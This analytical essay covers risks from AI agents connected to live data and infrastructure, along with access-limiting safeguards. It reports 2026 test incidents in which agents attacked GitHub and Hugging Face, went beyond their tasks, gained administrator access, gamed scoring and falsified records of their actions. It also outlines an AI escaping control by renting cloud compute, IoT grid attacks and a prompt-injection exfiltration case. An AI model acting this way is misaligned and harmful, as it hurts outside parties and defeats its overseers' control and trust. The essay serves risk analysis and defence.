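Others see the start of a loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and says models can now cause loss-of-control incidents. The AI Security Institute says it had never before seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. In April, before most of the incidents, Verma and Tkeshelashvili argued that policymakers should consider Mythos Preview in terms of loss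 of control as well as misuse.

Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, uses the term "genie behavior" for agents that pursue the assigned goal but ignore limits that nobody thought to state. The term, presumably a reference to the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't want, fits parts of both views.

Two comparisons help separate the effects of poor security from those of the model's disposition. Reviews that Anthropic and the institute published on 23 October included replays of the GitHub attack from a fixed point in the original transcript. According to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026), Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models under similar conditions. Security was much the same for every model, so it can't explain that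 difference. OpenAI achieved its more than 100-fold reduction by changing the setup around the model, so the model's disposition can't be the only cause either.

The negligence view is weakest in its claim that the agents were obedient, because they did things no tester had asked for. Mythos 5 often continued even after the institute told it that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, and it acknowledged that it could cause harm. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents noted that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. Others set aside their own tasks to help the group, while a few refused to take part.

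The loss-of-control view also has a weakness, because people stopped the agents once they noticed them, and most of the agents were still trying to pass a test. But noticing took time, and when an alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the runs on 19 July, agents had already gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters.

Bengio's explanation would connect the two views. According to Financiarul, he thinks OpenAI's training probably rewarded successful cheating, because when the scoring software misses a cheat, the model still gets the reward and becomes more likely to use the same method again. This fits OpenAI's finding that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, and that the training reinforced them. If Bengio is right, better isolation would protect outsiders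 from these agents but would not remove their tendency to cheat.

The evidence so far isn't enough to establish how strong that tendency is. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, which defined the scope of their work, and they relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they call these agents often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained false records of what an agent had done, but all the falsification they saw was small in scale. According to The Decoder, METR wants fuller investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. It expects these to take weeks or months.

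### Safer ways to test on real data

The AI Security Institute has kept live testing but now requires a reason to grant internet access, which used to be the default in this kind of test. It is also building monitoring that can block an action during a run, and adding checks that each task has a permitted solution. These checks matter because many of OpenAI's agents were stuck on tasks that nobody had solved.

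Giving the model accurate instructions is an easier measure. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if its instructions had stated clearly which systems were part of the exercise. Clear instructions may be enough for some models, but the October results suggest they wouldn't be enough for Mythos 5.

Replays offer a compromise between recorded and live data. The model receives a real transcript up to a chosen point, and a simulator can take over from there. The starting point makes a large difference. Verma and Tkeshelashvili report that Mythos Preview did not begin sabotage unprompted in the institute's tests. But when its context showed sabotage already under way, it continued at twice the rate of earlier models, which a test that always starts from a clean context would miss.

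The utility could do the same with its pipes. It could run the model in shadow mode for a year, pick out the most difficult nights, and start a simulator from the real readings at the moment a decision was due. The model might notice the switch from real to simulated data, and the method covers only situations that have already occurred in some form. For the first live commands, the utility could choose a valve that can do little damage in any position and have an engineer stand beside it.

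## One system connected to many devices

A careful trial with one valve and one engineer shows little about what would happen if a thousand utilities ran the same model. The same error can then occur everywhere at once, a single security breach can reach every connected device, and whoever runs the system can see everyone's data.

### The same error everywhere at once

Suppose 1,000 towns each have a 1% chance per year that their model mistakenly shuts off the water for a day. If the towns fail independently, about ten lose water each year, on different days, and their neighbours can send tankers. If all the towns run the same model and the same circumstances trigger the mistake in every copy, the average is still ten towns a year, but all 1,000 lose water on the same day, about once a century. If each town's repair takes a specialist crew a day, a national reserve of 40 crews would need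 25 days to repair them all.

Most real cases lie somewhere between these two. If ρ is the correlation between failures in any two of n towns, the share of towns that fail varies as much as it would among this many independent towns:

$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$

With a correlation of 0.1 between towns, 1,000 towns are equivalent to about ten independent ones. Adding a million more barely changes this, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which here is ten.

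In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies, TechTarget reports. The effects were broad despite the small share of devices affected because CrowdStrike's customers included many businesses that other people depend on.

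CrowdStrike's update was neither an attack nor an AI error. Copies of a general model receive different contexts, so a flaw in their shared weights won't necessarily appear everywhere on the same day. It could appear everywhere at once if every copy received the same wrong weather forecast, or if the developer replaced the model in every town overnight.

Copies of a model can also cause trouble when none of them makes a mistake. Suppose one in 50 of Muse's 10 million users connects a five-kilowatt water heater, and every assistant does what its owner wants by waiting for the price of electricity to fall at midnight. If all 200,000 heaters switch on together, demand rises within seconds by 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large power station. The flash crash was similar, in that each trading program followed its own rule.

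### One compromise that reaches many devices

A botnet is a network of hijacked devices under remote control. The Mirai botnet began on 1 August 2016, when malicious software started spreading by itself among home routers, cameras and similar devices. It got in by trying a short list of factory-set passwords that owners had never changed. According to Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, the botnet initially doubled in size every 76 minutes.

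Sixteen doublings from a single device give about 65,000 devices and take just over 20 hours. This matches the early count in eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*. At that pace, Mirai would have reached its peak of 600,000 about four hours later, but it took almost four months. It had presumably run short of devices that accepted those passwords, and at least one later version added another way to infect devices. By the end of February 2017, Mirai was down to about 100,000 devices.

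An attacker who controls many devices can do far more damage than intended. On 21 October 2016, a Mirai attack flooded Dyn, a company that helped computers find websites by name, and many people could not reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal or Twitter. Bursztein thinks the attackers were after gaming services. A month later, a faulty version of Mirai disabled 900,000 of Deutsche Telekom's routers in Germany in an attempt to take them over. Its author said at his trial that he had never meant to disable them.

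*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al., 2017) concludes that even beginners' methods can take over enough cheap devices to threaten some of the best-defended targets. Mirai had to find and break into each device separately. A shared assistant already has its users' permission to operate their devices, so an attacker who took over the company's service could control those devices without finding and breaking into each one. Instructions planted on a web page that many copies of the assistant read might have a similar effect, but only through the copies that followed them.

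### From connection to catastrophe

For a connected system to cause a catastrophe in a country's power or water supply, five things have to happen. The system must reach enough devices and have the authority to make them act. Their actions must have a large physical effect, the damage must spread, and people must fail to repair it in time. The chance of catastrophe is the product of the five chances, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened:

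$P = p_{\text{reach}} \times p_{\text{authority}} \times p_{\text{effect}} \times p_{\text{spread}} \times p_{\text{no recovery}}$

If each of the five steps has a 30% chance of success, the product is 0.24%, but at 80% each it is 33%. The number of steps is therefore reassuring only if some of them are unlikely to succeed, and a more capable attacker might raise the chances of several at once.

There is strong evidence that software can reach other devices and systems. The Mirai botnet reached hundreds of thousands of devices, and in 2026 AI agents reached outside systems during tests. But an attack on a power grid needs enough devices connected to that particular grid, and a botnet scattered across the world might not have them.

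Authority is a separate requirement, because a hijacked camera can send internet traffic but can't open a valve. *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) recounts how, in December 2015, attackers gained control of the systems that three Ukrainian electricity distributors used to run their networks. The attackers disconnected 30 substations for three hours, and about 225,000 customers lost power. They had to break in to get that authority, whereas someone who links Muse to household appliances through Tuya's add-on grants it willingly, though only within the limits set for each device.

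### Hijacked appliances and the power grid

The evidence for a large physical effect comes mostly from simulations. A power grid can store little electricity, so generation has to match demand from moment to moment. If demand jumps, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 50 or 60 cycles a second. Automatic controls usually add power within seconds. If the frequency falls too far first, generators disconnect to protect themselves, which reduces the power supply further. A jump in demand can also overload a transmission line. When that line disconnects, its power moves to other lines, which may then overload too.

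In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) used simulations to test whether an attacker could start such a failure by switching on many hijacked household appliances at once. They assumed that the attacker already controlled the appliances. In a small model of the western US grid, a 30% rise in demand disconnected every generator. In a model of the Polish grid at its summer 2008 peak, a 1% rise caused 263 lines to fail and cut off 86% of demand. That 1% corresponds to 210,000 air conditioners, or one for every 67 Polish households.

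The Polish result depended heavily on the condition of the grid. With data from 2004, when fewer lines were near capacity, the same 1% rise caused one line to fail and nobody lost power. Soltan and colleagues warn that they did not fully model the controls that limit damage after a first failure, so the cascades they simulated may be the worst case.

Huang and colleagues added many of those controls and simulated a North American regional grid with more than 5,000 connection points. The most important control is automatic load shedding, which cuts off selected groups of customers when the grid's frequency falls too low. It spares hospitals and other critical users.

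| Sudden change in demand | Soltan and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Up 1% | Poland 2008: 86% of demand cut off; Poland 2004: no outage | No protection needed |
| Up 10% | Poland 2004: 46% of demand cut off | 5% of demand cut off, no cascade |
| Up 30% | Small western US model: all generators disconnect | Up to 25% of demand cut off, no system-wide blackout |
| Down 30% | | 25% of generation disconnects, frequency recovers |

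The studies differ in the number of appliances as well as in the outcomes. Soltan and colleagues needed only 90,000 air conditioners to raise demand by 30%, because their model grid carried about 300 megawatts. The same percentage rise in Huang and colleagues' grid would take about 24 million. Huang and colleagues also doubt the Polish result. Operators must run a grid so that it survives the loss of any single component, and a grid that collapses after a 1% rise in demand probably breaks that rule.

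Their own result also has limits. They assumed that the protections work, although misconfigured devices have contributed to real blackouts, and they spread the extra demand evenly across the grid. In the 10% case, avoiding a blackout still required disconnecting about 4,100 megawatts of customer demand. In the 30% case, parts of the grid drifted to different frequencies, which would leave them more vulnerable to another failure.

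Later studies have not settled the dispute. In *MaDIoT 2.0*, Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022) argue that an attacker who knew the grid's current state could do much more damage by choosing when and where to act. Cardenas also co-wrote the more reassuring 2019 paper. In *MaDIoT 3.0*, Rodríguez-Pérez, Matanza and colleagues (2025) call such knowledge a strong assumption, since operators usually protect this information well. In their simplified European grid, attacks rarely succeeded with fewer than 500,000 devices of three kilowatts each, even though triggering a single protection counted as success. Spreading the extra demand over more places also weakened the attack.

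*Confronting the Threat* compares two standard test grids and finds attacks far more likely to succeed on the New England model than on the European one, so a figure from one grid can't be applied to another. None of these studies used a real attack. They do support the narrower conclusion that enough household appliances acting together can force a grid to cut off customers, but that a national blackout would need either a fragile grid or an unusually well-informed attacker.

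A live feed could provide some of the knowledge needed by the attacker Shekari and colleagues describe. Grid operators already publish some current data, and Soltan and colleagues advise them to reconsider which details they release. *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks*, a later paper from the same line of work, proposes setting generators in advance so that no line overloads immediately after such an attack.

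### How long recovery takes

The town's water supply would survive a three-hour power cut like Ukraine's. With 1,000 cubic metres in the tank and demand at 60 an hour, the taps would keep running for almost 17 hours after the pumps stop. But restarting a grid after a system-wide blackout takes days, according to Huang and colleagues, and by then the tank would be empty unless the treatment plant had its own generator.

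Soltan and colleagues found that hijacked appliances could also disrupt the grid's restart after a blackout, when few generators are running and a small jump in demand has a larger effect. An attacker who kept control of the devices could therefore cause a blackout and then interfere with the recovery.

Recovery also depends on whether people can make repairs remotely. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reports that, after the update, staff had to fix each computer by hand unless their organisation could automate the work. Fixing 8.5 million computers at 15 minutes each would take more than two million hours. Many affected services still returned within days because thousands of organisations worked at the same time and could fix their most important machines first.

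None of these cases went through all five steps. In Ukraine, the attackers had the authority and caused a physical effect, but recovery was quick. Mirai reached many devices but did not control power equipment. CrowdStrike's update caused widespread disruption but did not damage the computers themselves. A catastrophe would need to combine features that have so far occurred separately.

### Warnings about AI-run botnets

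Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. According to Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, he described a network of AI agents linked by malicious software that could cause billions of dollars in damage, and more if AI grew more powerful without safeguards. He cited the Hugging Face attack as evidence. The Free Press Journal reports that he had written in June that the most advanced models posed "very real risks" to cybersecurity and could disrupt financial systems and critical infrastructure.

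Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from new technologies, describes how such a system might get beyond its developer's control. It could contact a cloud computing provider and arrange to run on outside computers, where the developer could no longer switch it off. Whoever is paying for the computers may not know it is there. It could then spread by breaking into more hardware or by obtaining money, such as Bitcoin, to rent it. Aguirre doesn't think an AI would have an obvious motive to attack a hospital, but he finds it easier to imagine criminals or hostile governments using one against infrastructure.

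John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thinks an AI takeover of the internet is unlikely any time soon. The Mirai malware was small enough to run on a camera, but today's most capable models need large data centres, so few places could host a copy. This is a strong objection to the idea that a frontier model could hide copies of itself in millions of homes.

This objection is weaker against a botnet that an AI system directs from a distance. The hijacked devices could run simple programs while the model ran in one data centre and sent them orders. Mirai's devices similarly took orders from central servers. Defenders could shut the system down at the data centre once they found it. Aguirre's scenario therefore depends on how easily the system could rent computers unnoticed and move to others before defenders found it.

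Other sceptics, including the computing professor Vishal Misra and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, blame the 2026 incidents on careless security. They may be right, but a botnet can do damage without having a goal of its own, as the versions of Mirai that disrupted Dyn and Deutsche Telekom did.

Amodei's timetable is much harder to assess than the general risk. His figures come from a forecast, and as head of a company that sells AI, he knows the technology unusually well and has an interest in how people see it. The security of the targets also matters, because Google can strengthen its defences quickly, while a school, a hospital or a water treatment plant may need years.

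### Interlocks, varied equipment and manual operation

Three features of real infrastructure make the chain harder to complete. The first is the local safety interlock, a device that prevents a dangerous state regardless of the commands it receives. A spring-loaded valve on a water main opens when the pressure gets too high, and no command sent over the internet can keep it shut. The automatic load shedding in Huang and colleagues' simulation is similar, since each relay responds to the frequency it measures locally.

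An interlock protects only against the dangers its designers foresaw. A pressure valve won't stop a model from sending out badly treated water at normal pressure. Interlocks that run as software on the same network may also be vulnerable to the same attacker.

Equipment also varies from place to place. If a flaw affects one brand of pump controller with 10% of the market, the other 90% of pumps keep working. Mirai's slow growth after its first day shows how much this variety can help. However, a general model is useful partly because it can operate many kinds of equipment, and shared software such as Tuya's add-on presents them all in one format. Two towns with different pumps could still fail together if both depend on the same model or add-on.

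The third protection is that people can operate equipment by hand. The Ukrainian distributors sent crews to the substations and switched the power back on manually. If the town has 36 motorised valves and each takes 15 minutes to reach and turn, one engineer needs nine hours to set them all, and three need three hours. Manual operation works only while the utility still employs people who know the valves. If the utility saves money by replacing two of the three engineers with a model, it also triples the time it needs to recover when the model fails. If a fault hit every town at once, neighbouring towns could not lend staff.

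### One view of everyone's data

Combining live data can be dangerous even if the system never controls a device. The town's water meters can locate a leak, but a reading every minute also shows when someone gets up at night or goes on holiday. With data from phones, cameras and payments, the same system could work out whom that person met. States have long been able to collect more recordings than their staff could watch. AI can review much of what staff can't, and some writers have argued for using it this way.

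In a 2012 article, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether humanity should build a global "AI nanny". He argued that people might develop a dangerous technology, such as an uncontrolled superhuman AI, before they understand how to make it safe. If nations can't agree to wait, he suggested, a more limited AI could prevent dangerous developments while people work out how to proceed. This AI would be somewhat more intelligent than people and connected to worldwide surveillance systems, building controls and large numbers of robots.

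Goertzel proposed several restraints on the AI nanny. It would be strongly inclined not to change its own goals, would avoid actions that most people would oppose if they knew about them in advance, and would have to hand over control after a fixed period. He thought the idea was worth studying but was not certain it was wise.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a technology that lets almost anyone destroy a city. His example is a world in which nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make at home. The case for surveillance then runs as follows:

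1. Continued invention may produce a technology that lets a small group cause mass destruction.
2. Among billions of people, some would use it even if they expected punishment or death.
3. Society could survive only by stopping nearly all of them before they acted.
4. Stopping them would require watching almost everyone, almost all the time.

Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag", a device that everyone wears around the neck. AI interprets recordings from its cameras and microphones as they arrive. If something looks suspicious, a human officer watches the feed and can question the wearer or send the police. The system blurs intimate images and can hide identities until investigators need them.

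Bostrom calculates that if monitoring one person cost $140 a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that would be about $1.1 trillion, or about 0.8% of world output adjusted for price differences between countries and slightly over 1% at market exchange rates. At GPT-5.4's list price, processing one picture a second from each tag would cost about $19,700 per person per year, or 140 times Bostrom's figure, if no pictures were filtered out first.

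The second difficulty is false alarms. Suppose the system monitors 8 billion people, wrongly flags one person in 10,000 each day, and 1,000 people a year really are planning mass murder. Officers would review 800,000 false alarms a day and about three real ones. If each officer reviewed 50 a day, this would take 16,000 officers, which is affordable. But they might not still be paying attention when a real alarm came, since there would be almost 300,000 false alarms for every real one.

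### Who controls the feed

Both proposals would give enormous power to whoever controls the surveillance system. They could use a feed meant for finding home-made bombs to find the organisers of a strike, a journalist's sources or an opposition party's meeting. The privacy protections on Bostrom's tag are software, so the people who run the system could switch them off. Goertzel's rule about majority opposition has a similar weakness, because the AI nanny would have to predict what most people would oppose while controlling much of the information on which they based their opinions.

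Bostrom recognises that such surveillance could help a tyranny last, which would itself be a catastrophe, and he doesn't recommend building the system immediately. He argues only that if easily made weapons of mass destruction did appear, a society without the means to prevent their use might not survive. The fourth step of his argument is the hardest to accept, because for some technologies it might be enough to control a rare material or a specialised machine, which wouldn't require everyone to wear a camera around their neck.

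The choice between the two dangers also depends on timing. A global monitoring system takes time to build, so a state that waits until a dangerous technology appears may be too late. A state that builds the system early takes on its risks for certain, to protect against a technology that may never appear.

Rulers have usually needed many people to watch a population or fight a war, and those people could refuse or leak what they knew. AI weakens this limit on rulers' power. Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense began in 2017, uses AI to find vehicles, buildings and other possible targets in drone and satellite images. In February 2024, an official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that the technology had helped identify targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month, and that people checked its results.

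*Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco's study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes exercises in which a US Army corps used Maven's software. With it, about 20 people did targeting work comparable to that of a cell of roughly 2,000 during the Iraq War. The smaller group costs less and may make fewer mistakes. But if one person in 200 would report an unlawful order, a cell of 2,000 would include about ten people who would report it, while a cell of 20 would have a 90% chance of including none.

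Companies could also control such a system. In the January 2026 essay covered by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and included AI companies among those who might abuse it. A company whose assistant reads the email, payments and home sensors of millions of customers holds part of the feed that Goertzel and Bostrom imagined. Its customers joined voluntarily and can disconnect, but the assistant also picks up the voices and messages of other people who did not choose to take part.

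## Limits on what a connected system may see and do

It is much easier to list every valve, file and network a model can reach than to find out what the model would do with them. The people who connect a model can therefore limit its access before anyone knows how capable it is or what its goals are. Researchers, regulators and developers have all based rules on this idea.

### What a system could reach

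*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023), written for Apollo Research, starts from an AI system's effects on the world and works backwards through their causes. One of the closest causes is the system's affordances, the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as an internet connection.

They distinguish three kinds of capability. Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do with any imaginable affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with any further affordances it could obtain from its present position:

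$\text{contextual} \subseteq \text{reachable} \subseteq \text{absolute}$

GPT-4 might have failed to add two six-digit numbers unaided, but with a web browser it could have found an online calculator. In the town, a model behind a one-way link can only write advice, but it could open valve 14 if it persuaded the duty engineer to give it a password.

Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit whenever someone proposes to change a system's affordances. Such changes include new tools and actuators, training on live data, weaker safeguards and more users. The utility would need one audit before the model gained control of a valve, and another before 1,000 towns adopted it. Sharkey and colleagues also want developers to release systems in stages and expand access only if the previous stage looks safe. The proposal is demanding because they deliberately put safety ahead of cost and political feasibility.

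A live feed makes such audits harder. Sharkey and colleagues count a model's prompts and the databases it searches as parts of the system, because a hacking manual in a database, for instance, could give the system a new ability. They want a new audit when a database changes, and they note that a database that grows during use needs constant auditing. Nobody can audit a feed that changes every second, but the utility can audit the feed's sources. That is enough for a gauge that sends only numbers, but not for the open web, which could put instructions for almost any skill into the model's context.

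### Taking the utility through the steps

The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), also from Apollo Research, suggests controlling three things, one of which is affordances. It argues that experts don't agree on which capabilities would let an AI system escape human control, which smaller skills make up those capabilities, or at what level they become dangerous. Policymakers may wait a long time for agreement, so the playbook concentrates on factors outside the model.

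The first is the deployment context, meaning where a system works and what it does there. A model that transcribes old military documents is in a low-stakes context, while the same model in a targeting system is in a high-stakes one. A context is high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and complexity or lack of time makes the failure likely to spread. Critical infrastructure is one of their examples. They would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

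The other two factors are affordances and the permissions that govern their use. A model might have access to a social media site and permission to read posts but not to publish them.

For each affordance, such as a sensor feed or internet access, the deployer asks whether the task requires it and what harm it could allow, then limits it through permissions. The deployer grants only the permissions the task needs and weighs the benefit of each against the loss of human oversight. The deployer also considers whether a more advanced system could manipulate people into giving it more affordances or permissions. The deployer should repeat the review at set intervals and whenever the risk changes, for instance when a more capable model replaces the old one.

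Stix and colleagues work through the example of an email assistant. They remove its internet access, because the user can supply what it needs, and let it archive messages but not delete them. It sees only which times in the calendar are taken, not the appointments. A similar review of the utility's adviser might produce these limits:

| Connection | Does the adviser need it? | Possible harm | Limit |
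|---|---|---|---|
| Live readings | Yes | A route into the plant | One-way link |
| Repair log | Yes | Erasing the record of a fault | May read and add entries, not delete |
| Internet | Only for the weather forecast | Leaked data, attacks on outsiders | Ordinary software fetches the forecast |
| Crew calendar | Yes, to see who is free | Leaked private appointments | Free or busy times only |
| Messages to residents | Useful | A false warning about the water | Engineer checks and sends drafts |
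| Gauge calibration | No | A hidden shortage | No access |
| Valves | No, if an engineer can respond in time | Contaminated water | Recommendations only |

Mistakes in supplying drinking water can do serious harm, but the risk also depends on what the model is used for. A model that only writes the utility's newsletter doesn't need live sensor data or internet access. A model that advises the engineer is riskier, even if it can't control the valves, because the engineer acts on its recommendations. The utility would also have to consider whether the effects of one mistake could spread, for example if low water pressure forced a hospital to cancel surgeries.

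### Least privilege

These limits follow the principle of least privilege, which is to give a program or person only the access the job requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the idea of task-by-task access back to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975. Organisations granted access by role instead, because nobody could reset an employee's permissions for every task. An AI agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the necessary permissions each time. The utility's model could have access to the east-side readings while it investigates a complaint there, then lose that access when it finishes.

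*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that limiting only which tools a model may use is too coarse. If the utility did let a model operate valves, permission to use the valve tool could mean turning one valve by a tenth or closing all 36. The utility would also have to decide whether the current step calls for a valve change, which valve the model may move and how far, how much data comes back, and what access the model may pass on to another agent.

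### Official guidance for industrial plants

Operational technology, or OT, means the computers and devices that run physical processes. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. The guidance uses the Purdue model, which sorts a plant's equipment into levels. At the town's utility, gauges and valves are at level 0, pump controllers at level 1, the operators' screens at level 2 and site-wide records at level 3. The business network is at levels 4 and 5.

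According to the guidance, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, where they might detect early signs of a failing pump. Language models typically work in the business network, possibly on data exported from the plant. The guidance doesn't forbid other arrangements. It comes closest to a prohibition in stating that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can produce plausible but false information.

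Safety here means physical safety. The utility's model could suggest an order for repairing pipes, but it shouldn't decide whether water with an odd chlorine reading is fit to drink. Leaving that decision to an engineer doesn't remove the risk, since she could make the wrong choice based on a reading the model fabricated.

CISA recommends pushing data out of the plant so that the AI system needs no standing access to the plant's network. If data has to cross into the business network, the utility should use one-way transfers and a monitored holding area.

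The agencies also advise limiting how much an AI controls equipment without a person involved, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. The plant should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and operators should decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must be to trigger that switch. Logs should record the AI's actions under its own identity, separate from any person's. Staff need to keep their manual skills and learn to check the AI's output against other instruments and their own senses.

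An industrial plant can also acquire AI without planning to, because some equipment now comes with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. A utility that keeps its own language model away from the plant could still introduce another by buying a pump with one built in. CISA advises buyers to demand details about the AI in the contract, ask whether the product can run without a constant connection, and keep the power to disable AI features.

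The guidance is voluntary, and CISA notes that current international AI standards are mostly designed for office computing, not industrial equipment.

### The EU's rules and OpenAI's label

The European Union has binding rules, but those relevant here don't apply yet. Its AI Act of 2024 classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introductory text gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, build in logging, and make sure people can oversee, override and stop it. A utility using the system would have to assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months.

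These duties were due to begin in August 2026. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as water supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Much as in the *Playbook*, the rules in this part of the Act depend on how a system is used. The same model could be high-risk when used to detect burst mains but not when used to write the newsletter. The Act also regulates the most capable general models directly. Stix and colleagues note that the Act's code of practice for these models requires developers to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of them.

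OpenAI lets developers choose whether to give Codex, its coding assistant, internet access so that it can look things up. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, the settings screen marks this option "Elevated Risk" and explains what changes, what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate. Features with this label are optional and fall outside OpenAI's standard warranties. OpenAI may remove the label once it decides its safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

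The label informs people without limiting what they can do. It mostly warns about hidden instructions, which mainly threaten the person who turns the feature on. But July's attack harmed Hugging Face, an outside company that had no say in OpenAI's settings. OpenAI also profits when customers use more features, so it is not an independent judge of when to remove a warning.

### When the model can widen its own access

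Supporters of least privilege argue that its protection doesn't depend on the model's ability. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* points out that nobody can misuse a credential that was never issued, however sophisticated the agent.

A limit on one credential applies only to that credential, and an agent may find a different one, as agents did on GitHub in the AI Security Institute's tests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, raises the question of what it means to deny an agent something it can get another way.

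Sharkey and colleagues warn that a capable enough system might persuade researchers to connect it to the internet, even if all it can do is talk to them through a terminal.

This weakens the claim that limiting access avoids the need to assess capability. Stix and colleagues' checklist asks whether the system could manipulate people into giving it more access, and nobody can answer that without knowing how persuasive the system is. The approach therefore works best for models that can't widen their own access. Stix and colleagues mostly accept this. They present their framework as useful now and in the near future, and expect that advanced systems may eventually get around it.

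They expect AI systems will then end up with enough ability and access to cause a disaster, through either misaligned goals or an ordinary malfunction. They call every deployment a roll of the dice because no one can rule out a malfunction in advance.

The long-run risk of disaster depends on whether the yearly risk falls. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of disaster over a century is 63%. At a constant 0.1%, it is about 10%. If the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every ten years, the total never exceeds about 18%, however long people use such systems. Stix and colleagues are right that limits can't bring the risk to zero, but their conclusion that disaster is the likely outcome holds only if the yearly risk doesn't fall fast enough.

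### Harmless permissions that combine

Two permissions that are safe separately can be dangerous together. The utility could close either valve 14 or valve 15 without trouble, but closing both might cut off the hospital.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an office agent that a user asks to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's rule.

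They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
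| The same facts, with the combined result spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of spelling out the result is uncertain, because after statistical adjustment the change could be anything from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 more. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They may do worse in real work, where unsafe requests are rare and less expected.

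Software that tracked where each file's contents came from did better, detecting 89.2% of violations. When Hossain and colleagues let it block actions, one agent's rate of unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

Least privilege also makes it easier to check combinations of permissions. Six permissions can combine in 57 ways, so the utility's staff could review them all in an afternoon. With twenty permissions, there are about a million combinations. OpenAI's Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps, which makes about 8 million pairs, not counting larger groups. Permissions held by different agents can combine too, and *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking for such combinations across a whole organisation before the agents start work.

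### Approval by habit

Many of these limits rely on a person to approve important actions, and people get used to approving them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review was a factor in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

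One remedy is to have users set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on an AI reviewer, and a third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

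The group with rules blocked the least overreach, 20 percentage points less than people who approved each action and 14.5 points less than the AI reviewer. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until later. People had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

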